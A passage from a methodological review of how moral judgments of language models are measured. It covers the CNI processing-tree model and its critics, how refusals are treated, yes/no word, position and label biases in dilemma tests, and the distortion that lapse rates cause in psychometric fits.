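| Version | Proposed action | The ransom would buy | Norm favours | Consequences favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, benefits exceed costs | Veto the payment | Weapons that kill many | Inaction | Action |
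| Norm forbids, costs exceed benefits | Veto the payment | Food for families | Inaction | Inaction |
| Norm requires, benefits exceed costs | Approve the payment | Food for families | Action | Action |
| Norm requires, costs exceed benefits | Approve the payment | Weapons that kill many | Action | Inaction |

### The processing tree

The CNI model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree. With probability C, the respondent chooses whatever has the better consequences, even if a norm forbids it. Otherwise, the respondent follows the norm with probability N. If neither happens, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I, so an I of 0.5 means no leaning. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the paths that end in action gives four equations:

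P(act | norm forbids, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm forbids, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, the rates of acting are 36%, 16%, 76% and 56%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives C, and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. The CNI model thus implies that a change in consequences changes the rate of acting by the same number of percentage points whether the norm forbids the action or requires it. Because the model fits four rates with three parameters, this is the only check on the model that the rates allow.

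The order of the steps is a convention. A tree with the norm step first would produce the same four rates with C = 0.33 and N = 0.40. Comparing the sizes of C and N is therefore a risky way to judge whether a respondent cares more about consequences or norms.

### Two levels instead of a scale

A psychometric function describes how choices change across many values of a quantity, whereas the CNI model uses two levels of consequence. Its C is the difference between two choice rates, so it depends on where those levels fall on the curve. With the baseline curve from the medicine example, comparing 10 people with 1,000 (choice rates of 7% and 93%) would give a C of 0.86, but comparing 1,000 with 10,000 (93% and 98%) would give 0.05. A low C can therefore mean that both levels lie on the same flat part of the curve.

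C also changes with the criterion. For the two versions in which the norm forbids the action, C equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The reluctant, ready and balanced models from the signal detection example would all have a C of 0.30, although the balanced model has a lower d′ than the other two.

The inaction parameter, I, also differs from the leaning k in the choice formula. The leaning k affects every decision and can outweigh a weak preference between outcomes. The parameter I applies only when neither consequences nor norms have determined the response, so it can never override them.

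### Three open models

Wu and Deng tested Qwen1.5 14B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 on 12 scenarios from earlier research with people, each in four versions. The models had to answer yes or no and rate their certainty, without explaining their answers. The table gives the rates of "yes" and the fitted parameters for prompts stating that nobody could observe the decision.

| Model | Forbids, benefits greater | Forbids, costs greater | Requires, benefits greater | Requires, costs greater | C | N | I |
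|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.2% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence all three models far more than consequences do. The rates support the claim about norms for Qwen and Llama, which almost never accepted a forbidden action but often accepted a required one. The same rates are much weaker evidence that consequences don't matter.

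Qwen accepted required actions more often when the costs exceeded the benefits. C is a probability and can't be negative, so the fit sets it to 0 and predicts 50% for both versions. DeepSeek-R1 also has a C of 0, but better consequences raised its "yes" rate by 8 points when the norm forbade the action and lowered it by 17 points when the norm required the action. A C of 0 in this table can therefore hide a reversal or two opposite shifts that cancel out.

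Qwen's rates for forbidden actions were already zero, so worse consequences could not lower them. These zeros also raise I to 1.00, its maximum.

None of these differences is well established, because the effective sample is much smaller than the number of answers. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, but at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical. Of the 24 rates for the observed and unobserved conditions, 23 are exact twelfths, as expected if all ten answers to each dilemma agreed. Qwen's apparent reversal would then be a difference between five and seven scenarios out of 12. Wu and Deng report a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for such rates, but 12 independent scenarios would give about 28.

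The effects of social context depend on equally few answers. When Qwen had to agree with a partner instead of deciding in parallel, its N fell from 0.33 to 0.21, a drop Wu and Deng report as significant at p < 0.01. The underlying rates changed by the equivalent of three dilemmas out of 48.

The table of parameters also contains errors. Qwen's N is 0.50, but its 95% interval is given as 0.87 to 1.13, which excludes the estimate and includes impossible values above 1. Its I is 1, but the interval is given as 0.43 to 0.57. The table probably swaps the two intervals.

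The most striking difference between the models is how readily DeepSeek-R1 said "yes", accepting most of the forbidden actions. "Yes" means acting in all four versions of a dilemma, so the inaction parameter I also includes any preference for the word "yes" itself, as k does in mirrored frames.

### Groups of models

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used CNI dilemmas to explain a change in models' judgments after discussion. They compared six models answering alone with groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, then each privately rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In dilemmas about directly harming someone to benefit others, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas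 with indirect harm.

With all six models pooled, ratings on the CNI dilemmas rose significantly only where the norm and the consequences both favoured action (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues infer that discussion raised C and left N and I unchanged. This would match a study of human groups by Rokosz and colleagues, which found that only C increased.

The inference does not follow from the result. Keshmirian and colleagues compared average ratings and did not report estimates of C, N or I. In the processing tree, the rate of acting when consequences and the norm both favour it is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I. A higher C would raise this rate, but so would a higher N or a lower I. A higher C should also have at least as large an effect when consequences favour an action that the norm forbids. In the numerical example, raising C from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 8 points in that case and only 3 points when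 both favour action. The comparison is rough because ratings are not choice probabilities, but it suggests that a higher C is not the best explanation.

The one discussion that the appendix prints in full suggests another possibility. Two copies consider whether a parent may choose which of two children to hand over for fatal experiments, when refusing would doom both. Their scores rise from 2 and 3 to 6, and the copies cite each other's higher scores as they raise their own. If discussion makes copies more approving in general, a fitted CNI model would show this mainly as a fall in I.

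The results for individual models are hard to use. Keshmirian and colleagues describe both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 as becoming more utilitarian about forbidden actions with good consequences, but the coefficients have opposite signs (+0.43 and −0.87). In a separate set of dilemmas about harmful actions and omissions, Qwen3 groups became more accepting of the actions and Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting. An average over such models is weak evidence about the inaction bias of any one of them.

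### The dispute over norms that require action

Baron and Goodwin criticised the CNI model in 2020, Gawronski and colleagues replied the same year, and Baron and Goodwin published a rejoinder in 2021. One of Baron and Goodwin's objections is about responses they call "perverse", which go against both the norm and the consequences when the two agree. They argue that such responses are common because the scenarios are ambiguous, which makes the scenarios unsuitable for measuring inaction bias.

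They also argue that a norm against doing harm is stronger than a norm that requires action. In many of the dilemmas, the required action is to stop a colleague or superior. Doing so might hurt that person's feelings, provoke retaliation or weaken lines of authority, so the consequences also differ between versions.

In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer judge that the reply dealt with the objections about the order of the dilemmas and the interpretation of the parameters, but that other objections remain unanswered. According to the rejoinder, the versions differ in both norms and consequences, so comparing them cannot isolate inaction bias.

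Suppose N can take one value when the norm forbids an action and another when it requires one. With C = 0.2, the equations then give exactly the rates in the numerical example (36%, 16%, 76% and 56%) for every row below.

| I | N when the norm forbids | N when the norm requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The top row describes someone with no inaction bias who takes prohibitions more seriously than duties to act, as Baron and Goodwin expect. The CNI model gives the middle row because it assumes that N is the same for both kinds of norm, and yes/no answers can't test that assumption. In the more extreme case of Qwen, the published fit gives a total inaction bias, but the fitted rates are equally compatible with no inaction bias, perfect obedience to prohibitions and complete disregard for duties to act.

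### Adding an option to skip

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the assumption by letting people skip a dilemma when they were undecided. In their extended tree, if neither consequences nor norms determine a person's response, the person skips with probability S and otherwise acts or does nothing as before. Each of the four versions of a dilemma has three possible responses, which gives eight independent rates. These are enough to estimate four values of C, two of N, and one each of I and S.

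In the first experiment, 486 people judged ten scenarios in all four versions. N was 0.16 higher when the norm required action (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27), the opposite of what would follow from Baron and Goodwin's argument. C was close to zero when the norm required an action whose costs exceeded its benefits, and higher in the other three versions. The results of a second experiment, with 1,040 people, again supported using separate values.

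Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that being asked whether to veto a plan makes respondents suspect that something is wrong with it, which would raise N. They attribute the low C to a double negation, because respondents have to reject a refusal. The low C may have a simpler explanation if the experiment followed the paper's printed example, in which producing a vaccine kills 100 people. In the version where a veto should do more harm than good, the vaccine saves only 100 lives, so the consequences give no clear reason to let production go ahead. The mix-up may be confined to the printed example.

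Unequal values of C also need not mean that people weigh consequences differently between versions. For example, a person's log-odds of acting might start at −1, then always change by 1 in the direction that consequences favour and by 1.5 in the direction that the norm favours. Better consequences would then raise this person's rate of acting from 3% to 18% when the norm forbids the action, and from 38% to 82% when the norm requires it. The CNI model would need two values of C to describe this pattern, whereas a logistic model needs only one weight for consequences.

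In the first experiment, the violations had little effect on the overall conclusions, because models with equal values and models with separate values gave similar average parameters and similar correlations with personality. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer warn that this may not hold for other data, and that researchers can't check this without extending the model.

### When norms and consequences conflict

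The extended tree still has no place for someone who feels torn. If consequences decide the answer, the norm has no influence, and people skip only when neither has moved them. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, add a step for dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences favour different answers. With probability Con, the respondent notices the conflict. The respondent then resolves it with probability Res, and otherwise skips. A resolved conflict goes to consequences with probability C/(C + N) and to the norm otherwise. For a forbidden action with good consequences, the probability of skipping is

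P(skip) = Con(1 − Res) + (1 − Con)(1 − C)(1 − N)S

Dilemmas in which the two agree keep only the ordinary route to skipping, with probability (1 − C)(1 − N)S.

The new scenarios also address the objection about authority. In them, an assistant has already selected the harmful action, believing that the respondent wants it, so the respondent can reverse it without defying anyone. Perverse responses were less common than in published CNI studies.

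People skipped more often when norms and consequences conflicted. In an experiment with 1,013 people, participants also rated themselves as feeling more torn in these dilemmas, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Individual estimates of Con correlated with this difference in ratings at only 0.34 in one group and 0.13 in the other, so Con is a weak measure of how conflicted a particular person feels.

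The earlier test may therefore have exaggerated the differences between versions, because its tree had no conflict step and could fit the extra skipping only by changing C and N. But strong differences remained in the new data, so conflict does not account for all of them.

Another experiment assigned 605 people to choose between action and inaction, either with or without a third option to skip. Those who could skip but still chose action or inaction were more confident in their answers. The CNI model failed to reproduce the average response rates in the two-option group, while the Conflict model reproduced them in the three-option group. The comparison was uneven because the Conflict model had many more parameters and was fitted to different data. Even so, the CNI model's failure in its original format is a serious problem for it.

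### Refusals as a third response

Language models often refuse to answer even when refusal isn't offered as an option. Wu and Deng note that the CNI dilemmas contain sensitive words, which may make the dilemmas unsuitable for closed models such as GPT-4. How an evaluator should treat refusals depends on where they belong in the CNI model's processing tree.

Suppose a model refuses only when neither consequences nor norms have decided the answer, like the people in the first skip experiments, and that it refuses in a fraction S of those cases. Counting refusals as inaction, as Singh and colleagues did, then replaces I with S + (1 − S)I. A model with no preference between action and inaction (I = 0.5) that refuses in half of these cases would appear to have an I of 0.75. Discarding the refusals preserves I but inflates C and N. If the true values are C = 0.2 and N = 0.5, and S = 0.5, the remaining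 answers give estimates of C = 0.25 and N = 0.67.

If the model instead refuses because of violent wording, before consequences or norms affect its response, the refusal belongs at the start of the tree. Discarding refusals is then harmless if they are equally common in all four versions. To check for this kind of refusal, an evaluator could ask a factual question about the same story, such as how much money the kidnappers want. A model that also refuses that question is probably reacting to the content rather than the choice.

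If refusals cluster where norms and consequences disagree, that would suggest something like the Conflict model. The wording would have to be equally violent in all four versions, since otherwise differences in wording could explain the cluster.

Offering an explicit answer such as "undecided" would help distinguish indecision from refusal, as long as the evaluator records the two separately. The instructions would need to stay fixed, because skip rates can vary with them. In the second of the earlier skip experiments, people skipped 3.9% of dilemmas when the instructions discouraged skipping and mentioned a typical rate of at most 10%, and 12.8% when the instructions encouraged skipping and mentioned a typical rate of at least 25%.

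Models may also choose a neutral option far more often than people do. If a model always gave a neutral answer, as happened in *Mind the Gap*, there would be no choices from which to estimate C, N or I.

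## Format effects: answer words, order, labels and verdicts

In the mirrored frames and the CNI dilemmas, a preference for the word "yes" or "no" could be mistaken for a view about whether to act. Each word also approves or rejects the proposal, and comes first or second in the instruction "Answer yes or no".

An evaluator can catch a contradiction by reversing the question once, from "Do you approve of diverting the medicine?" to "Do you oppose diverting the medicine?" But if the model answers "no" to both, the evaluator cannot tell from these two answers whether it favours the word "no", the option printed last, or a negative verdict on whatever the question proposes.

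Even trivial changes in presentation can affect models' moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)", and they argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. Huang tried to measure the effect of each part of the format separately. Huang gave 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, to ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

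### A stance without yes or no

Each dilemma has a cost-benefit course, which causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and a rule course, which follows the rule. In the medicine example, diverting the batch is the cost-benefit course.

To find out which course a model favours, Huang first asked for numerical ratings. There were 24 versions of the rating question, which combined two scales (0–10 and 0–100), three wordings (whether the action is acceptable, is right or should be done), two directions of the scale and the two courses. With all ratings converted to a range from 0 to 1, the stance is

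θ = mean rating of the cost-benefit course − mean rating of the rule course

A model that rates diverting at 0.4 and leaving the medicine at 0.6 has θ = −0.2. A value of zero is a tie.

Format also affects the ratings, but the effects are fairly small. θ typically varied by 0.14 across equivalent versions of the question, while the 18 dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the 2 points on the scale in every configuration. About 90% of the variation between versions came from the format and 10% from random sampling.

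Ratings can also reveal a real difference of opinion. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a θ of +0.99, while all 22 other configurations were below zero. Gemini also argued for the sacrifice in its explanations and chose it in free text, so a misread scale is unlikely to account for the result.

### The flip pair

Huang's basic unit for yes/no answers is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the response. For the answer word, let p₊ be the probability of favouring the cost-benefit course when "yes" expresses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" expresses it. Then

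z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance z is positive if the model favours the cost-benefit course, and the bias b is positive if it favours "yes". Both run from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model is asked 100 times whether it approves of diverting the medicine and answers "yes" 30 times. Asked 100 times whether it opposes diverting, it answers "yes" 40 times and "no" 60 times. Both "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second favour diverting, so support for diverting is p₊ = 0.30 on the first question and p₋ = 0.60 on the second. This gives z = −0.10 and b = −0.30. Average support is 45%, a slight preference for leaving the medicine where it is, and the model also has a clear leaning towards "no".

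Put more simply, a consistent model's rates of "yes" to the two questions add up to 100%. Here they add up to 70%, and b is the difference.

This calculation changes the result of an earlier study. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, first as a neutral choice (such as "Valid" or "Void") and then in several yes/no forms. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, with one exception on the "disagree" questions. But for "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose "Void" in the neutral version, although "no" here means "valid". The next table uses Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions but treats the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair.

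| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

On this pair, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o is almost balanced. This does not establish a preference for the word itself, because the instruction in both questions printed "Yes" before "No", and the lean could come from that order.

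### Separating the word from its position

Huang therefore varied the printed order as well. If b₁ is the bias when the instruction reads "yes or no" and b₂ is the bias when it reads "no or yes", then

word bias = ½(b₁ + b₂)

position bias = ½(b₁ − b₂)

With b₁ = −0.30 and b₂ = −0.10, the word bias is −0.20 and the position bias is −0.10, so the model favours "no" and whichever word comes last. An evaluator who used only the usual order would measure the sum of the two biases, −0.30, which Huang calls the apparent bias.

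The table shows four configurations without reasoning. Its last column comes from questions that replace "yes" and "no" with letters.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Attachment to the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
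| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91, which means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. We can therefore learn almost nothing about its moral views from its answers to either question alone. The exact figure is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of matching questions had a readable answer to every question. Missing answers are unlikely to account for a bias this large, though.

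Some bias of this kind is common. After correction for multiple tests, at least one component differed from zero in 20 of the 23 configurations.

### Labels and the affirmative verdict

Varying both the question and the printed order still leaves the word "yes" tied to the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang told models to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight versions of each question combined approving or opposing, the two possible meanings of "A", and the two printed orders. Averaging over all eight cancels out any preference for a course of action, a letter or a position, and leaves a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks, which Huang calls verdict attachment. For GPT-5.6-Luna it was +0.42, which means the model chose the letter for "yes" 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent model.

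Letter labels can also bias responses. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no verdict attachment, but it favoured "B" over "A" by 0.40. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning favoured "B" by 0.32 but had no measurable preference between "1" and "2". The verdict attachment can also depend on the labels. Sonnet 5's was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. Luna's was more stable, between +0.16 and +0.42 across five pairs of labels and three reasoning settings.

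Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test passes exactly those models whose largest bias it cannot detect, but Luna's results allow another interpretation. In a plain yes/no question, saying "yes" also gives the affirmative verdict, so the word bias should include any verdict attachment. Yet Luna's word bias was only −0.03. Either a preference of about 0.45 for the word "no" cancels the attachment, or the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. Luna's other results favour the second explanation, because it had no clear preference between the Chinese words for yes and no, and it preferred "I do" to "I do not" by 0.29. If the second explanation is right, the yes/no test correctly found almost no bias in plain yes/no questions.

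Verdict attachment also depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. Huang repeated the experiment with questions that name the opposite action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", along the lines of "Should the hospital divert the medicine?" and "Should the hospital leave it with the patient?" Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero, while its apparent yes/no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35, so it would pass one balanced test and fail the other. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the preference for "no" became stronger.

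One reason may be that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites, since someone with no opinion can truthfully answer "no" to both. Huang's measure treats them as opposites, so it would record that person as biased towards "no". Luna's pattern is harder to explain this way, because answering "yes" to both is a contradiction.

An evaluator who wants only the stance can ask half the questions about approving and half about opposing, so that verdict attachment cancels in z. If every question has the same polarity, verdict attachment distorts the estimate of the stance.

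### What reasoning changed

A model asked to reason may not do so. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and with an allowance of 8,000 tokens it typically used seven tokens. Comparing these settings would therefore provide little evidence about reasoning.

When models reasoned at some length, the largest apparent biases shrank, from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. But reasoning did not reduce every bias. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's position bias almost disappeared (from −0.13 to −0.02), while its word bias stayed at about −0.15. GPT-5.4-mini was balanced without reasoning but leaned towards "yes" with it, by 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. In Luna, the apparent bias stayed at about −0.08, while the verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

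The Sonnet 4.6 result is less secure than the others because Huang's main decoder, the program that extracts the answers, could not read 35% of the replies at maximum effort. In that condition the model often put its answer in bold with a full stop inside the bold text. A more lenient decoder gives a word bias of −0.11, which is still not clearly different from the bias without reasoning.

Huang also collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others, while the model's behavior was changing. Between June and August 2026, under the same model name and with reasoning switched off, a related measure of order bias shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the yes/no bias on the same questions was −0.273 both times. The model also began to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model name stay fixed but the software around them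 can change, and Huang could not determine what had changed. The change in order bias was measured on only 11 groups of matched questions, so its size is uncertain, but this drift could explain part of the apparent effect of reasoning on position bias.

Himmelreich's trolley results showed that a single rate can drift. Here one component moved while another did not, so a model may have changed even if its overall score is stable. An evaluator can check for drift by repeating some identical prompts. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to 98.8% of them after two weeks, and Luna to only 85.6% after three to fourteen days. An evaluator can also alternate between settings during collection so that drift affects them all equally.

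### Why an average bias can mislead

The average bias depends on the choice of dilemmas as well as on the model. A model that firmly favours one course will choose it whichever word expresses it. In terms of the flip pair, b can never exceed 1 − |z| in size, so a test made up of easy dilemmas would make any model look unbiased. To allow for this, Huang fitted the curve

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

This is a pair of psychometric functions in which the stance θ replaces the number of lives. Both have slope 1/s, and their crossing points are at θ = −m and θ = +m. The offset m measures how far the answer word shifts the choice, in units of the stance, and s is the width of the transition between favouring one course and favouring the other. The ratio m/s plays the same role as the leaning k in the mirrored frames. Taking θ from separate ratings is new, and these ratings provide a scale for the bias.

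The next table gives the bias b for two models with the same offset, m = −0.1.

| Stance θ | b if s = 0.2 | b if s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.93 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The more decisive model reverses almost completely at an exact tie and has no visible bias on the other two dilemmas. A test without close dilemmas will not detect this bias.

Huang used the fit to examine three configurations with an average word bias close to zero.

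| Configuration | Average word bias | Dilemmas near a tie | m | s | Huang's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | 17 of 18 | −0.03 | 0.30 | Robust |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.06 | 3 of 18 | −0.06 | 0.05 | Masked by saturation |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.06 | 7 of 18 | −0.02 | 0.03 | Unresolved |

GPT-5.4-mini showed no bias despite ample opportunity to do so. Calling it "robust" is still too strong, as Huang concedes in the supplement, because the 95% interval for m runs from −0.12 to +0.09. That range includes the −0.11 offset found for Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, which counts as a bias elsewhere in the study.

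For Gemini, the fit implies that at an exact tie the model would favour the cost-benefit course 23% of the time when "yes" expresses it and 77% of the time when "no" does. But m is small, and the predicted bias shrinks to −0.05 by θ = 0.2. The bias therefore matters a great deal if a test uses dilemmas that the model finds evenly balanced, but hardly at all otherwise. The estimate also depends on very few dilemmas, and the interval for m/s reaches zero.

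Opus 5 is so decisive that its answers are compatible with anything from no bias to a very strong one at a tie.

The formula also shows that the average of two curves with different crossing points is shallower than either. With the values fitted to Haiku 4.5 (m/s = −1.11), its slope at the midpoint is about 25% lower. Averaging "approve" and "oppose" answers over a range of n would therefore remove the word bias from the crossing point but make the model look less sensitive to lives than it is. Fitting both curves together, with one slope and two crossing points, avoids this.

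Huang argues that s reflects how closely a model's choices follow its stance, and is not just a by-product of random sampling. All calls used a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open-weight models, s roughly halved when they reasoned, although sampling still followed their token probabilities as expected. A higher temperature would presumably still increase s, because it flattens any curve fitted to single-token answers.

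### What the fit assumes

The fit has no intercept, so it predicts that a model with tied ratings will choose each course half the time once the word bias is removed. But a model may rate both courses as equally acceptable and still choose more often to leave things as they are. In Haiku 4.5, the average θ was −0.05, but the average z from its yes/no answers was −0.24, which suggests that its choices favoured the rule course more than its ratings did. Without an intercept, the fit will tend to absorb such a gap in s, making the model look less decisive.

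Assuming that the word shifts both curves by equal amounts imposes the same restriction. For example, shifting one curve by 0.3 and the other by 0.1 in the opposite direction is equivalent to shifting them by 0.2 in opposite directions and adding an intercept of 0.1 to both.

Huang's curve also has no lapse terms, so it predicts that the bias fades to zero as dilemmas become easier. If a model instead answered "no" 20% of the time regardless of the question, b would be −0.20 for every dilemma, including the most clear-cut. In Sonnet 4.5 the bias did fade, so fixed "no" answers are probably not its main cause.

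θ is itself an estimate, and for the most decisive models its error matters. In Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, θ varied by 0.10 between the 12 equivalent ways of measuring it. If these are a fair sample of possible formats, their average has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the fitted s. The true transition could be even sharper.

Huang rightly treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis, which leaves at most 18 observations however many calls a model answers. Even 18 overstates the number of independent observations, because several dilemmas are action and omission versions of the same story and there are only 12 distinct stories. Huang's simulations treated the 18 dilemmas as independent, and even then, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90% of the time on average.

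In the only real test of the fit so far, Huang used Haiku 4.5's fitted m and s and its ratings of ten new dilemmas to predict its biases before decoding its yes/no answers.

| Component | Average on the old dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The prediction was closer than the old average for the word bias but further off for the position bias. It was poor for individual dilemmas, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed biases. This weakly supports the claim that m and s describe a model independently of the dilemmas used to estimate them.

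### Free-text answers

Huang's free-text answers use no answer code. They cover 21 configurations and 12 versions of the instruction. Two judge models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, classified each response as choosing the cost-benefit course, choosing the rule course or making no clear commitment.

The judges agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 responses that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found that the response committed to a choice and the other found that it didn't. Reversing the order of the options in the judges' instructions changed no committed verdict. Huang classified 120 deliberately difficult responses by hand and disagreed with a judge about the direction of a choice only once. Huang and the judges agreed less often on whether a response made a choice at all, so the most common errors probably involve hesitant answers.

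The transcribed decisions matched the ratings fairly well. Within each configuration, Huang correlated the average decision on each dilemma with θ. The median correlation was 0.87, and the correlation with the balanced yes/no stance, z, was equally high. This is good evidence that the models had fairly stable preferences among these dilemmas, even when their raw yes/no answers were almost all "no". It doesn't cover Haiku 4.5, which had the second-largest apparent bias but was not in the main free-text data.

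A high correlation shows that two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but their results can still differ by a constant amount. If a model were uniformly more reluctant to act in free text than in its ratings, the correlation could be perfect even though the crossing points differed. All the methods also used the same stories, with the same default and the same description of the options. An inaction bias triggered by the story would therefore affect ratings, yes/no answers and free text alike, and would make them agree more closely, so free text cannot replace mirrored frames.

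Huang cites the high rate of commitment as a reason to doubt that models answer "no" to both questions because they are neutral. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction that the supplement prints in full begins "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action, so even a model without a preference would have to choose one.

Agreement between several ways of asking also does not show that a model would act on its answer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with what the models did when they wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods or gave advice. The scores did not predict the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Dilemmas may predict behaviour better, because the model chooses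 an action in a described case instead of agreeing with general statements. Huang's data cannot test this, because the models only stated what they would do.

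## Lapses: answers that ignore the question's content

The lapse rate does not depend on the quantity being varied, whereas a preference for the word "no" has less effect as a dilemma becomes more clear-cut. A model that lapses on 5% of questions about 1,000 people will also lapse on 5% of questions about a million. A fit that leaves out the lapse rates γ (towards acting) and λ (towards not acting) gets the slope and the crossing point wrong.

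### Leaving lapses out of the fit

Suppose a model's true slope is 1, and let x count the tenfold steps in n from its crossing point, which is then at x = 0. The model never lapses towards acting, but on 5% of questions it lapses towards not acting. At x = 6, its choice rate is

P(act) = 0.95 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.948

The logit of 0.948 is about 2.90. A lapse-free logistic curve through this point and through one half at x = 0 therefore has a slope of 2.90/6, or 0.48, which makes the model's sensitivity to lives look halved. The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

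| Farthest value tested (x) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rate | 84% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Slope if lapses are ignored | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Testing a wider range of n usually helps to locate a crossing point, but here it makes the slope estimate worse. Different lapse rates also distort comparisons between models. If another model has the same true slope but lapses only 1% of the time, the calculation at x = 6 gives it a slope of 0.73, so it looks 50% more sensitive than the model with 5% lapses.

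A real fit uses all the tested values instead of two. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. This gives stray answers to easy questions a lot of influence. On a lapse-free curve with a slope of 1, the probability of not acting at x = 6 is 0.25%. If the model fails to act 5 times in 100 there, that result is about 30,000 times as probable with a slope of 0.48 as with a slope of 1, so the fit flattens the curve.

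*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) shows how a single lapse can distort a fitted slope. An observer completes six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task. In the easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 right, then blinks and guesses wrongly on the last. With the lapse rate λ fixed at 0, this error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit can adjust λ, the slope is 1.062.

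Wichmann and Hill simulated experiments with lapse rates (λ) of up to 5% and seven ways of spacing the test values. Fixing λ at 0 made the slope up to 30% too low. Collecting more data did not reduce this bias, and it narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. Fixing λ at a small number such as 0.02 worked only if the true rate was within about 0.01 of it. They therefore recommended letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and reported that slopes and thresholds were then "essentially unbiased" with at least 480 trials.

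The limit of 0.06 suits trained human observers. Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. If an evaluator counts refusals as "no" and a model refuses a fifth of the questions, λ will hit this limit and the fit will again flatten the curve to account for the remaining refusals.

### Why freeing the lapse rate is not enough

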